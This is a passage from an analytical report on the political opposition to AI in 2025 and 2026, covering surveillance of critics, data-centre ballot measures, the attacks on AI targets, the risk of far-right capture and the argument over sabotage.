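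Philadelphia's fusion centre went further in a bulletin that treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk from violent extremists (Sledge and Biddle, 2026, *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*). The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly. The centre's examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot crusade in the novel *Dune*. The centre admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, objected that it was associating popular and legitimate political concerns with terrorism.

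The centre sent out this bulletin in December 2025, four months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, so those attacks can't have prompted it. Militants can give a government a better excuse for watching lawful critics, but this government's agencies had started watching them before the attacks.

By September 2026 national politicians were also accusing AI's critics of disloyalty. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reports that President Trump published a series of posts blaming opposition to AI on a Chinese conspiracy. Two days after the first post, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthered a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, had to notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not name any protests. Klippenstein infers from the timing that it was aimed at AI's critics, which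 is plausible but not proven.

*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that month that the AI developer was also working on a system to follow anti-AI activism. In November, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) described a campaign by AI industry groups to have the government class AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the change, argues that nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. Boguslaw's sources expect the main effect to be more surveillance of individual critics, because the designation would let companies and federal police share more information about citizens. Both could be right, since data centres may need protection and officials could still use the information for other purposes.

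The civil-liberties objection comes from the right as well as the left. Boguslaw writes for a progressive magazine, and *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in the right-wing *New American*, makes much the same complaint, that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. The two magazines overlap on this point but agree on little else. Still, shared anger at surveillance could bring people together, as anger at Covid restrictions did in Germany, and some of them might meet the far right that way.

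Surveillance of lawful critics could strengthen authoritarian politics even if no opponent of AI ever joins the far right. If a government that cared less about rights were elected later, it would inherit the files on protesters, the habit of sharing information and the vague definition of "extremist".

### Whether treating critics as threats makes attacks likelier

Several researchers who study anti-technology violence think officials and executives could make it worse. At an event covered by The National, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada said that constant talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make vulnerable people feel that violence is their only option. He complained that executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. In his view, New York State's temporary halt to data centre construction, together with published studies of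 the centres' effects on water and the environment, helps narrow the accountability gap. Lubrano added that people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism.

Michael Varga, who wrote HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, is a former counterterrorism officer who now sells a threat-detection product, so he has some interest in finding threats. But he insists that legitimate criticism of AI is not extremism and that the attacks don't prove a unified movement exists. He would have police look for the point at which someone stops opposing a policy and starts fixating on particular people as enemies, which is a much narrower test than Philadelphia's.

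The evidence that repression radicalises people is suggestive at best. Wasow's model predicts sympathetic coverage when the police attack peaceful marchers, so heavy-handed policing might help the moderates. Repression may also help end violence, since England hanged Luddites and frame-breaking eventually stopped. The UC Davis surveys bear more directly on the researchers' worry, because people who said they had given up on politics between 2022 and 2023 tended to become more supportive of violence. Giving up on politics resembles the feeling that Veilleux-Lepage describes, though it is different from being watched by the police. Among people who already thought violence was usually or always justified in 2022, no life event in the survey was associated with a change of mind. Listening to critics may therefore do more to keep people from adopting that view than to change the minds of those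 who already hold it.

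## The opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026

AI's critics have much less in common than the Philadelphia police bulletin implied. They include campaigners who fear human extinction, actors who want to control how their voices are used, farmers who don't want a data centre next door, socialists, and some of Donald Trump's keenest supporters. By December 2026 the far right did not appear to have captured any of their main campaigns, and the known suspects in attacks on AI targets did not appear to come from it. But the opposition is now large enough to be worth leading, and a few nationalists would like to lead it.

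### Campaigners, unions and neighbours

The campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction come closest to a movement against AI as such. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe. Its members lobby politicians and hold legal protests. Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area started in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AI that could surpass humans. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to court for it. Blocking doors can be illegal, but it is neither sabotage nor violence, so it doesn't make Stop AI militant.

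Neither group has obvious roots on the right. Holly Elmore, who has led PauseAI's American branch, used to work on animal welfare. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest for abortion rights. Their case against AI is not partisan, since they warn of a system that could kill everyone, regardless of politics.

Unions and artists mostly make narrower demands. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. In 2025, video-game performers ended a strike that had lasted nearly a year after winning rules on digital copies of their voices and bodies. These demands concern pay and consent, and employers can grant them without giving up the technology, as they could have granted most of what the Luddites wanted.

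The Teamsters, a large union that represents many American lorry drivers, have closer ties to the right. Their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has taken up the union's demand for a human driver in self-driving lorries. This looks much like Richard Oastler's alliance with the mill workers of Huddersfield.

Opponents of data centres are probably the largest group opposing AI and the hardest to place politically. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites the research firm Data Center Watch, which found hundreds of local groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. An earlier report from the firm had counted 142 groups in 24 states, and found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed a project were Republicans. Residents complain about water pollution,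 electricity bills, constant noise and the lack of jobs once the building is finished. Wilkins's *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (2026) describes ordinary people across the United States risking arrest to oppose projects in their own communities.

Opposition has also spread abroad. Malaysia had its first protest at a data-centre building site in February 2026, and the Soufan Center lists similar disputes in Finland, France, Chile and the Netherlands. Aragon in Spain is the most interesting case for concerns about nationalism, because Amazon, Microsoft and other American companies have been building a hub there for the European market. Nationalists could easily exploit complaints about foreign ownership, yet people there seem to direct most of their anger at their own elected officials.

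### Politicians for and against

On the American left, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. His main objections are that billionaires own the technology and that it may destroy jobs, though he also takes the danger to humanity seriously.

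Hawley is the best-known critic of AI among Republican senators. He has written several bills with Democrats, including one from September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing. That same month he told a conference of national conservatives that Americanism could not coexist with transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits. This adds a national reason for opposing AI to the economic one. But the argument is conservative rather than far-right, and it doesn't rank citizens by ancestry.

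Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is a more worrying ally. In 2018 he told the French National Front to wear the word "racist" as a badge of honour, and he has spent years trying to link radical-right parties across Europe. His programme *War Room* has regularly featured Joe Allen, its "transhumanism editor", who presents AI as part of an elite's war on humanity. If the far right did capture opposition to AI in the United States, Bannon's audience would be an obvious place for it to start.

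In October 2025 Bannon also signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely. The other signatories included people who share almost none of his politics, such as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. This overlap gave Bannon some respectability, but no control over the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, or over anyone else who signed.

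The part of the right that holds power supports AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Bannon and Hawley opposed the plan, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Marc Andreessen's investment firm and other donors have put more than $100 million into a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation. By September 2026 Trump was blaming opposition to AI on a Chinese conspiracy.

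An American nationalist who hates AI therefore has to disagree with the president about it, and some do so loudly. But a movement will find it much harder to capture a cause that its leader regards as treachery. This could change after Trump, particularly if a Republican candidate decides that voters worried about AI matter more than the donors.

### Polls and ballots

Worry about AI hardly differs between Republicans and Democrats. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried in Pew's earlier surveys, but Democrats had caught up. In September 2026 Krištopaitytė wrote that 52% of all Americans worried about AI.

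Republicans and Democrats differ more on whether they trust the government to regulate AI than on whether they want rules. Pew found that 54% of Republicans, but only 36% of Democrats, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, probably partly because a Republican was president. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

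These numbers show that people on both the left and the right oppose AI. They also suggest that many Republican voters want something their government is trying to prevent. The German master artisans were in a similar position, which made it easier for antisemites to recruit them. Republican voters have more choices than the artisans had, because they can vote against a data centre without changing party.

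*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres that were decided on 3 November 2026. Voters chose the restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large projects.

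By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, which Trump won by 11 points in 2024. Voters there approved three complete bans and eight partial ones. Two more measures passed in Adams County, one of the most Republican parts of the state, where residents brought in zoning rules for data centres. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats that week, but their success can't explain why places like Adams County voted this way.

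The results exaggerate the national mood somewhat. Towns hold such votes where a company has proposed a data centre, or residents fear that one will be proposed, and where somebody has organised opposition. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Voters can also oppose a data centre without opposing AI, and many who object to the noise presumably use a chatbot at work.

News outlets with very different readers explained the votes similarly. Betz (2026) stressed electricity costs and local control in the Fox Business article *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Mahoney (2026) stressed utility bills and pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, published by Capital B, a news site for Black Americans. Mahoney also noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the industry for years. A far-right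 group would struggle to take over a cause with that history without driving out some of its founders.

The ballots also matter to the risk of violence, because someone whose town has just banned data centres has good reason to doubt the extremists' claim that nobody can reform the system.

### The attacks

Compared with all this voting and lobbying, the attacks are very few. These are the four best-known cases of 2026:

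| Case | Known or alleged motive | Politics | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, January: sabotage of power cables | Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed it as an attack on the fossil-fuel economy and on AI's demand for energy | Far-left, anarchist | German federal prosecutors took over the case, and the authorities offered a €1 million reward for information |
| Rome, around the start of April: alleged plot | Attacks on technology inspired by Kaczynski | Anarcho-primitivist, meaning an anarchist who rejects civilisation | Police detained one suspect; the allegations are unproven |
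| Indianapolis, 6 April: shots into councillor Ron Gibson's home | Opposition to a data centre he had supported, judging by the note | Unknown | Published accounts from May and June named no suspect |
| San Francisco, April: firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Fear that AI threatens humanity | No clear place on the left or right | Prosecutors charged a man from Texas; in July he was awaiting a preliminary hearing |

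We can infer less about ideology from the two American cases than the headlines implied. Whoever shot at Gibson's house left three words that could have come from a socialist, a nationalist or a neighbour who never votes. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that courts have yet to decide either case.

More is known about the man, then 20, accused of attacking Altman. According to the Soufan Center, his online activity moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to praise for martyrdom. Police say he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Lubrano adds that the suspect reportedly admired Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, and had talked about "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months before the attack.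 This anti-corporate idea has admirers with very different politics. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged in court in July, so his beliefs may be only part of the explanation.

The European cases are easier to place politically, and they are on the left. Vulkangruppe had already sabotaged Tesla's power supply in 2024. Lubrano also mentions an anarchist cell that allegedly damaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France on the same night as the Indianapolis shooting, cutting power to arms factories, which French anarchists would have targeted in any decade.

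The Rome suspect allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers, a far larger audience than any anti-technology cell has ever had, though following a page takes little commitment and many of the followers may have come for the jokes. In September 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti Calling on Masses* (Wilkins, 2026) described protesters wrecking an AI laboratory and leaving a call to "burn the data centers" on its walls, a slogan that, like following the page, doesn't identify anyone's politics.

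Lists of such cases tend to get longer as they are repeated. AlterNet, a left-wing news site summarising a report in the Guardian, includes the San Diego mosque attack because of the phrase "AI slop", although racism explains that attack far better. The Soufan Center (2025) describes demonstrators setting fire to a data centre in Kathmandu, Nepal, but the protests were about corruption and other grievances against the government, and the data centre had nothing to do with AI.

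### Counting the attackers, and their politics

Any count of left-wing and right-wing attackers also depends on the definitions. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, classifies violence in support of environmental causes or against capitalism as left-wing, and violence motivated by opposition to government authority as right-wing. A lifelong Republican who burned down a data centre to protect his well could therefore be counted as a left-wing terrorist, though he might be counted as right-wing if he attacked the town hall instead. An attacker motivated by the belief that AI will kill everyone would not fit easily into either category.

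Anti-AI attacks have been few, however they are defined. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, identified 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots in the United States in 2025 that involved known extremist movements, online radicalisation or violence over a grievance. The attacks killed 50 people. The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco killed nobody. If both had happened in 2025, they would have made up less than 3% of the combined total of attacks and foiled plots.

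*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), published by CSIS in October, considers the anti-AI violence so far together with how and why new terrorist causes emerge. Looking at older causes is useful because the handful of anti-AI cases is too small to show a trend, though it could still be the start of one.

In the United States, opposition to abortion and the defence of animals and forests both grew into large lawful movements with violent fringes. The worst violence took years to emerge. An anti-abortion extremist first murdered a doctor in 1993, twenty years after the Supreme Court established a right to abortion. Most anti-abortion militants shared the religious and conservative politics of their wider movement, and most animal and forest militants shared the radical left politics of theirs. A few brought in worse politics, such as Eric Rudolph, who bombed abortion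 clinics in the 1990s and had spent time among white supremacists when he was young.

If anti-AI violence follows the same pattern, the attackers' politics will be as mixed as those of the lawful opposition, at least until that opposition aligns with one political side. The cases so far fit this prediction. The politics of lawful opponents may therefore be the best available guide to the politics of future attackers.

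The attackers have some sympathisers, though not many. The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages after the attack on Altman's home, far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. Lubrano quotes one supporter's suggestion that "this should be a nightly occurrence". In the wider online discussion about AI, a small but growing number of comments are violent. Populists of any kind could use the most common complaints, which are that companies and governments don't care what AI does to people, that nobody asked the public, and that a few dozen people will end up with the money.

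### How campaign groups responded

The man accused of attacking Altman had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and he posted regularly on its chat server. The Soufan Center reports that this group and many other organisations worried about AI distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general. Anyone can join the chat server, just as anyone can join the Sierra Club. The group could not practically have known what a member would later be accused of, but it could make clear that the attack was against its principles.

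In November 2025 Stop AI announced that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member, who had refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The group cut ties with him. It warned the police and the AI companies because it feared he might get a weapon and use it against the companies' employees. WIRED reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that week.

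The dispute began with money and temper as well as principle, and there is no sign that the co-founder was moving to the right. He seems to have decided that peaceful methods were too slow for the danger he saw. His colleagues reported him to the companies they were trying to shut down, which was impressive and can't have been easy. It is about the clearest way to show a real commitment to non-violence. Richard Hunt's co-editors at *Green Anarchist* had an easier task, since they only had to refuse to print him.

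Groups that warn of extinction have a harder case to make against violence than groups that complain about noise. A person who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everybody may find an appeal to respect the law unconvincing. Critics such as Bokhari therefore blame the doctrine. Their argument has some merit, since the fear appears to have influenced the Altman suspect, but most people who share that fear are peaceful.

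There is also a practical argument against killing, which doesn't depend on respect for the law. Killing one executive would leave the company's staff, its computers and all its competitors in place. It would also reduce public support for the campaign, which would need a great deal of support to win a ban on superintelligence. Someone who wanted to prevent extinction and thought calmly ought to find this persuasive. People who are frightened or ill may not think calmly, which is a reason for groups to watch for members in distress as well as members with bad arguments.

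This danger is separate from capture, because nothing in the fear of extinction favours one race or nation over another.

Much of the right doesn't seem to see these campaigners as possible recruits. *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence* (Worrall, 2026), a post on a website that is sceptical of climate science, introduces its "human extinction radicals" with the line "Climate activism is so 2025". The line implies that opponents of AI are the same old environmentalists with a new cause. This dismissive view makes readers of the site less likely to join PauseAI and try to take it over.

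### The four signs, and what to watch for

No large campaign against AI appears to have a leader whose first loyalty is to the far right. Extinction-risk groups draw their leaders from software, animal welfare and protest movements, unions elect their own, and data-centre groups mostly consist of neighbours. The data-centre groups would be the easiest to enter. A local group with thirty members and a Facebook page has no waiting period or staggered elections, so a few energetic newcomers could control it within a month. They would gain little beyond a mailing list and some goodwill, because the hundreds of local groups have no central office to seize.

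Doctrine has changed very little so far. One publication worth watching is *The New American*, which belongs to the John Birch Society, a hard-right organisation long known for its conspiracy theories about communism. Its article *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads* criticises data centres for using enormous amounts of water and power, destroying farmland and raising bills, as an environmental group might. It then suggests that Americans "can also sense the political direction", which adds suspicion of the people in charge to the complaints about data centres. This suspicion isn't ethnic, and some of it is reasonable given what police agencies have been collecting on AI's critics.

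The far right would still need a story that presents AI as the work of outsiders. Bannon already has most of one, and antisemites have their own version. In early 2025 Bannon fell out publicly with Elon Musk over visas for skilled foreign workers, arguing that technology companies were using immigrants to replace Americans. It would be easy to claim next that the same companies now want to replace Americans with machines, and that the engineers who build the machines are foreigners. A campaign would have adopted this story if its leaflets changed from "this data centre will raise your bills" to "these people are replacing us".

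Followers are harder to judge because the polls and ballots show that people on both the left and the right dislike AI, but not whether anyone's politics are changing. The warning sign would be voters who first came to politics through a data-centre fight and then backed nationalist candidates on immigration as well. Researchers could check for this fairly cheaply in Ohio, where many towns have just voted, by interviewing the same activists now and again after the next presidential election.

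The attackers have not become far-right heroes either, as far as the published research shows. Neo-Nazis could easily adopt the Altman suspect as they adopted Kaczynski, whether or not he wanted it. A few memes would mean little, but it would be more serious if neo-Nazi channels began to treat AI companies as targets in their own right.

Whether lawful opposition keeps working will also matter. The towns that banned data centres in November 2026 did so under local rules, and the federal government has already shown it is willing to challenge state laws on AI. If courts or Congress overturned the bans, residents would lose their best evidence that voting can stop a project. Most would hire a lawyer or vote for somebody else. But persuading them that the system can't be reformed would become much easier, and Bannon would probably be among the first to invite people making that argument on air.

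## What the record implies for campaigns to slow or stop AI

Some of AI's best-known critics already share a stage with Bannon, so he doesn't have to wait for disappointed campaigners to come to him. Whether to appear with him is probably the hardest choice facing campaigns to slow or stop AI. They also have to decide how much to demand, how to organise and what to say about sabotage.

### Allying with the populist right

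On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) lists among the other speakers the president of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Amy Kremer, whose previous organisation arranged the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to lobby state legislatures from January. The assembly followed a declaration in March that, according to Dawn, set out 34 principles under headings such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power.

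The case for working with people like Bannon rests mostly on the number of votes needed. Trump opposes new limits on AI, so a law passed before January 2029 would need either his consent or two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Sanders wants a treaty with China, which would need two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had just ruled out a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Campaigns therefore have to win over Republicans, and campaigners who fear extinction are too few to do it alone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington against superintelligence.

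Opposition from both left and right has already worked once. In 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts that the objectors ranged from Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Bannon. The Senate rejected the plan almost unanimously. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck are "fighting for the same thing".

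Allies on the right may also give campaigners some protection, because a movement with many conservative members is harder to call left-wing extremism. Leicht, in *The devil you know*, argues that the industry's friends in government can safely attack AI safety campaigners because no Republican senator belongs to the safety camp. In an interview with Hayes, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Brian Merchant says he thinks the mixed membership of the movement against data centres is the only thing preventing a more concerted campaign against it.

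Critics on the left object that the alliance makes the far right respectable. The World Socialist Web Site accuses Sanders and the unions of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that already despises union leaders and Democrats, but the worry is reasonable. The Southern Agrarians lost much of their reputation by writing for Seward Collins, although he never controlled them. The Future of Life Institute has also been careless before. The site points out that in 2022 the institute offered a $100,000 grant to the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication known for antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute withdrew the offer before paying.

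The alliance may also break down when its members have to agree on policy. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders asked for a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. These demands are nearly opposite, because a treaty requires the two governments to trust each other enough to allow inspections of their computers, while a quarantine treats AI as something America must keep for itself. In Germany and Japan, the far right's anti-industrial allies lost this kind of argument every time.

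Sanders and Bannon also disagree about method. Sanders wants Congress to act, whereas Bannon would prefer an order from Trump, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum 2026). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Bannon, Kremer and a representative of the Future of Life Institute have signed an open letter asking for an order that would require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. An order would be quicker than a law, but a president can withdraw it. Campaigners who depend on Trump's goodwill also have a reason to avoid criticizing his other actions. Bannon seems unlikely to put pressure on Trump for long, since AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* describes him as a steadfast supporter who has hinted at plans for a third Trump term.

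Some people on the right make the reverse accusation. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that members of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk, secretly founded Kremer's present group, Humans First, to infiltrate the right. The left-wing critics treat the same group as the successor to her old one. Both sides are right to ask who controls the money and the mailing list, and supporters of the new coalition should be able to find out.

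*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* defends "ideological discomfort" by pointing out that Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. This is an odd example, because a liberal party expelled Navalny over his nationalism in 2007 and Putin is still in power.

Campaigners need Republican votes, but that doesn't mean they need Bannon. They can seek those votes from senators such as Blackburn and Hawley, and from conservatives who live near proposed data centres. Bannon has an audience, but he was already using it against the industry before anyone put him on a stage. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks the 2025 campaign succeeded because senators believed the anger on the right was genuine, and that this anger would have counted for less if AI safety groups had visibly organised it. He adds that PauseAI contributed very little compared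 with Bannon. Campaigners can therefore get most of the benefit by pursuing the same vote separately from him.

Campaigners who share a platform with other groups can limit the risk of far-right capture by agreeing on a written demand, keeping control of their own membership lists, and leaving if an ally starts to blame foreigners or Jews for AI. Some criticism of AI makes no ethnic claim but already uses language that an antisemite could easily adapt. At a national conservative conference in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "traitors to our nation" and described the industry as globalist.

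### How much to demand

A government could require safety tests or pause data centre construction next year. A ban on superintelligence is a far bigger demand, but it would leave nearly all existing technology alone, whereas Kaczynski's followers want to end the whole technological system.

Leicht argues against a mass movement for AI safety, partly because useful policy changes as the technology does. In his view, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable, and members tend to see a changed demand as a betrayal. Members also can't tell whether they are winning, because they can't measure the risk of extinction the way a road-safety campaign can count road deaths. He thinks such a movement will probably drift towards a more popular cause nearby, such as general hostility to corporations. He prefers separate groups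 that make small demands and each speak for a clear constituency, and mentions Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

Leicht fears populism in general, but one of his examples suggests he should worry more about the far right. He says the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united very different people behind one demand, and that nobody could move them to another cause afterwards, citing the weak results of the UK Independence Party (UKIP). But in 2024 a new party led by Nigel Farage, a former UKIP leader, won 14% of the vote. It campaigned largely on immigration, and most of its supporters had voted to leave. A single demand can evidently prepare voters for a nationalist party, at least when immigration was part of the argument from the start.

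Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition instead. In a poll it cites, extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, and a March 2026 protest in San Francisco about the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for Humans First, expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw far larger crowds. The article also claims that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet than throwing firebombs, and notes that decades of frightening climate warnings did not produce a wave of attacks on oil executives. This is fairly reassuring, but many climate activists were thinking about the second half of the century, while some people expect superintelligence within a few years and may be less patient.

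Broad coalitions also have drawbacks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking screenwriters, people who live near data centres and researchers who write about the singularity. A coalition that adopts everyone's causes may put off many of the people it needs. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* suggests that campaigners should fight over the political issues their goal requires, such as treaties and limits on computing power, and drop "hobby politics" such as immigration, feminism and housing.

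That is close to the Sierra Club's neutrality on immigration, which served the club well. But silence can be misunderstood, so even a group with no opinion on visas should say, before anyone asks, that it won't blame immigrants for what AI companies do. Anti-Tech Resistance has left such questions open and has spent much of the past two years under suspicion.

Small demands are the easiest for the far right to adopt, but they are also the easiest for everyone else to adopt, and a town that gets the ban it wants has less reason to turn to the far right. Parties won't compete for people who demand an end to industrial society, but that demand appeals to neo-Nazis who want a collapse for their own reasons. A demand to ban superintelligence falls between these two. Its main weakness is that nationalists may support it only until they think their own country could build superintelligence first.

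### Membership rules or no leaders

One advantage of leaderless groups is that they have no office to seize. Goedecke's essay on the Luddites explains that government spies had almost no success infiltrating them because each band consisted of men who had known each other for years. An entryist would have had the same trouble. Many groups opposing data centres are similar, since their members live on the same few streets.

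This protection disappears online because it depends on people knowing each other. According to Transformer, the man accused of attacking Altman's house had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". Nobody there could have known him the way Yorkshire croppers knew their neighbours. A network of strangers who share only a slogan can't remove anyone, and it can't credibly disown an attack because nobody has the authority to speak for it. Ned Ludd's name worked for the Luddites because any band could use it, and a nationalist could use a modern equivalent just as easily.

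Rules give an organisation the means to act against calls for violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut AI down. The centre's decision may have been hard on him, but it made clear that the centre opposed arson.

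The historical cases suggest that a written code of conduct matters less than having members who can vote and who use that vote. A code should at least rule out violence and ethnic scapegoating, and specify who decides when somebody breaks it. Even then, it can't stop a majority that wants to move right, or attackers who never join. Members can also use it against each other in disputes that have nothing to do with the far right, as happened in Lille, so accusers should have to produce evidence.

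### The argument over sabotage

The best-known recent defence of sabotage is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), in which Andreas Malm, a Swedish Marxist and human ecologist, argues that climate activists were wrong to rule out damage to property. Companies kept building fossil-fuel infrastructure through decades of peaceful protest. The movements that pacifists admire, such as the suffragettes and the campaign against apartheid, included people who destroyed property, and Malm thinks the moderates gained from them. He also thinks investors would put less money into new fossil-fuel projects if they expected to lose it. He opposes attacks on people, and he accepts that sabotage can turn the public against a cause.

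In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Gavin Mueller, who teaches digital media at the University of Amsterdam, argues that employers choose machines partly to control the people who use them, so workers who resist a machine are defending their power as well as their pay. He thinks the Luddites also learned to act together by breaking frames. He would rather slow technology down than follow the advice of nineteenth-century Chartists and socialists, who told workers to accept the machines and fight over who owned them.

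Supporters of sabotage can point to some public sympathy. Merchant told Hayes that people in several American states have been wrecking Flock cameras, which read number plates for the police, and that the public is on their side. He cites no poll, but he may well be right, since people already resent being watched by the cameras. It would be rash to assume that the public would also support attacks on data centres, which many people use every day without seeing them.

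Goedecke argues that Luddite tactics can't work against AI. The Luddites confronted a local employer over a local machine, and if he gave in, they kept their jobs for a while. But "a datacenter in China can take my job in Australia", so workers can't protect their jobs by breaking machines nearby. The Luddites also had precise demands that an employer could accept, whereas many people now dislike AI for reasons that no single company could address.

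This objection applies to lawful bans too. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, reports that her friends in the industry call data-centre moratoria pointless because companies will build somewhere else. She thinks they are probably right, but that people who feel powerless "grasp at whatever leverage they can get". Whether moving a data centre helps depends on what its opponents want. Moving it to another county satisfies a neighbour who dislikes the noise but does nothing for an illustrator who is losing work. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction needs an agreement among all the countries that could build it, and sabotage is more likely to make governments guard data centres like missile bases than to make them negotiate.

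The Captain Swing riots are the best historical evidence that militant action can hold back a technology, since threshing machines stayed out of use in much of southern England for a generation. But wheat had to be threshed locally, while people can use AI that runs in a data center in another country.

The moral dispute is partly about whether attacks on property stay limited to property. Malm's distinction between attacking things and attacking people makes sense, but it is hard to keep to in practice. The saboteurs in Berlin attacked only cables, but thousands of households lost power. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* adds that data centres are much better protected than looms were, and warns that people who can't reach the machines may attack other people instead, which it condemns. The Luddites went from breaking frames to killing William Horsfall in about fourteen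 months, even though their machines were easier to reach.

Malm's argument depends on lawful methods having failed, but against data centres they have mostly been working. Voters took the restrictive side in nearly all the local ballots of November 2026, and Merchant says that at one point about 30% of projects facing sustained opposition were being cancelled. A saboteur in one of those towns would overrule neighbours who can vote. People who want a global halt can more plausibly claim that politics has failed them so far. But they also need more public support than anyone else, and the studies of radical flanks give them little reason to think that destruction would bring it.

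Sabotage doesn't by itself turn people into nationalists. Malm has co-written a study of the far right's attachment to fossil fuels, and he plainly regards the far right as an enemy. But he can't control who uses his argument any more than Kaczynski could, and someone who blames immigrants or Jews for AI could accept everything he says about destroying property. An attack also gives a government that already watches peaceful critics a much better excuse for watching them.

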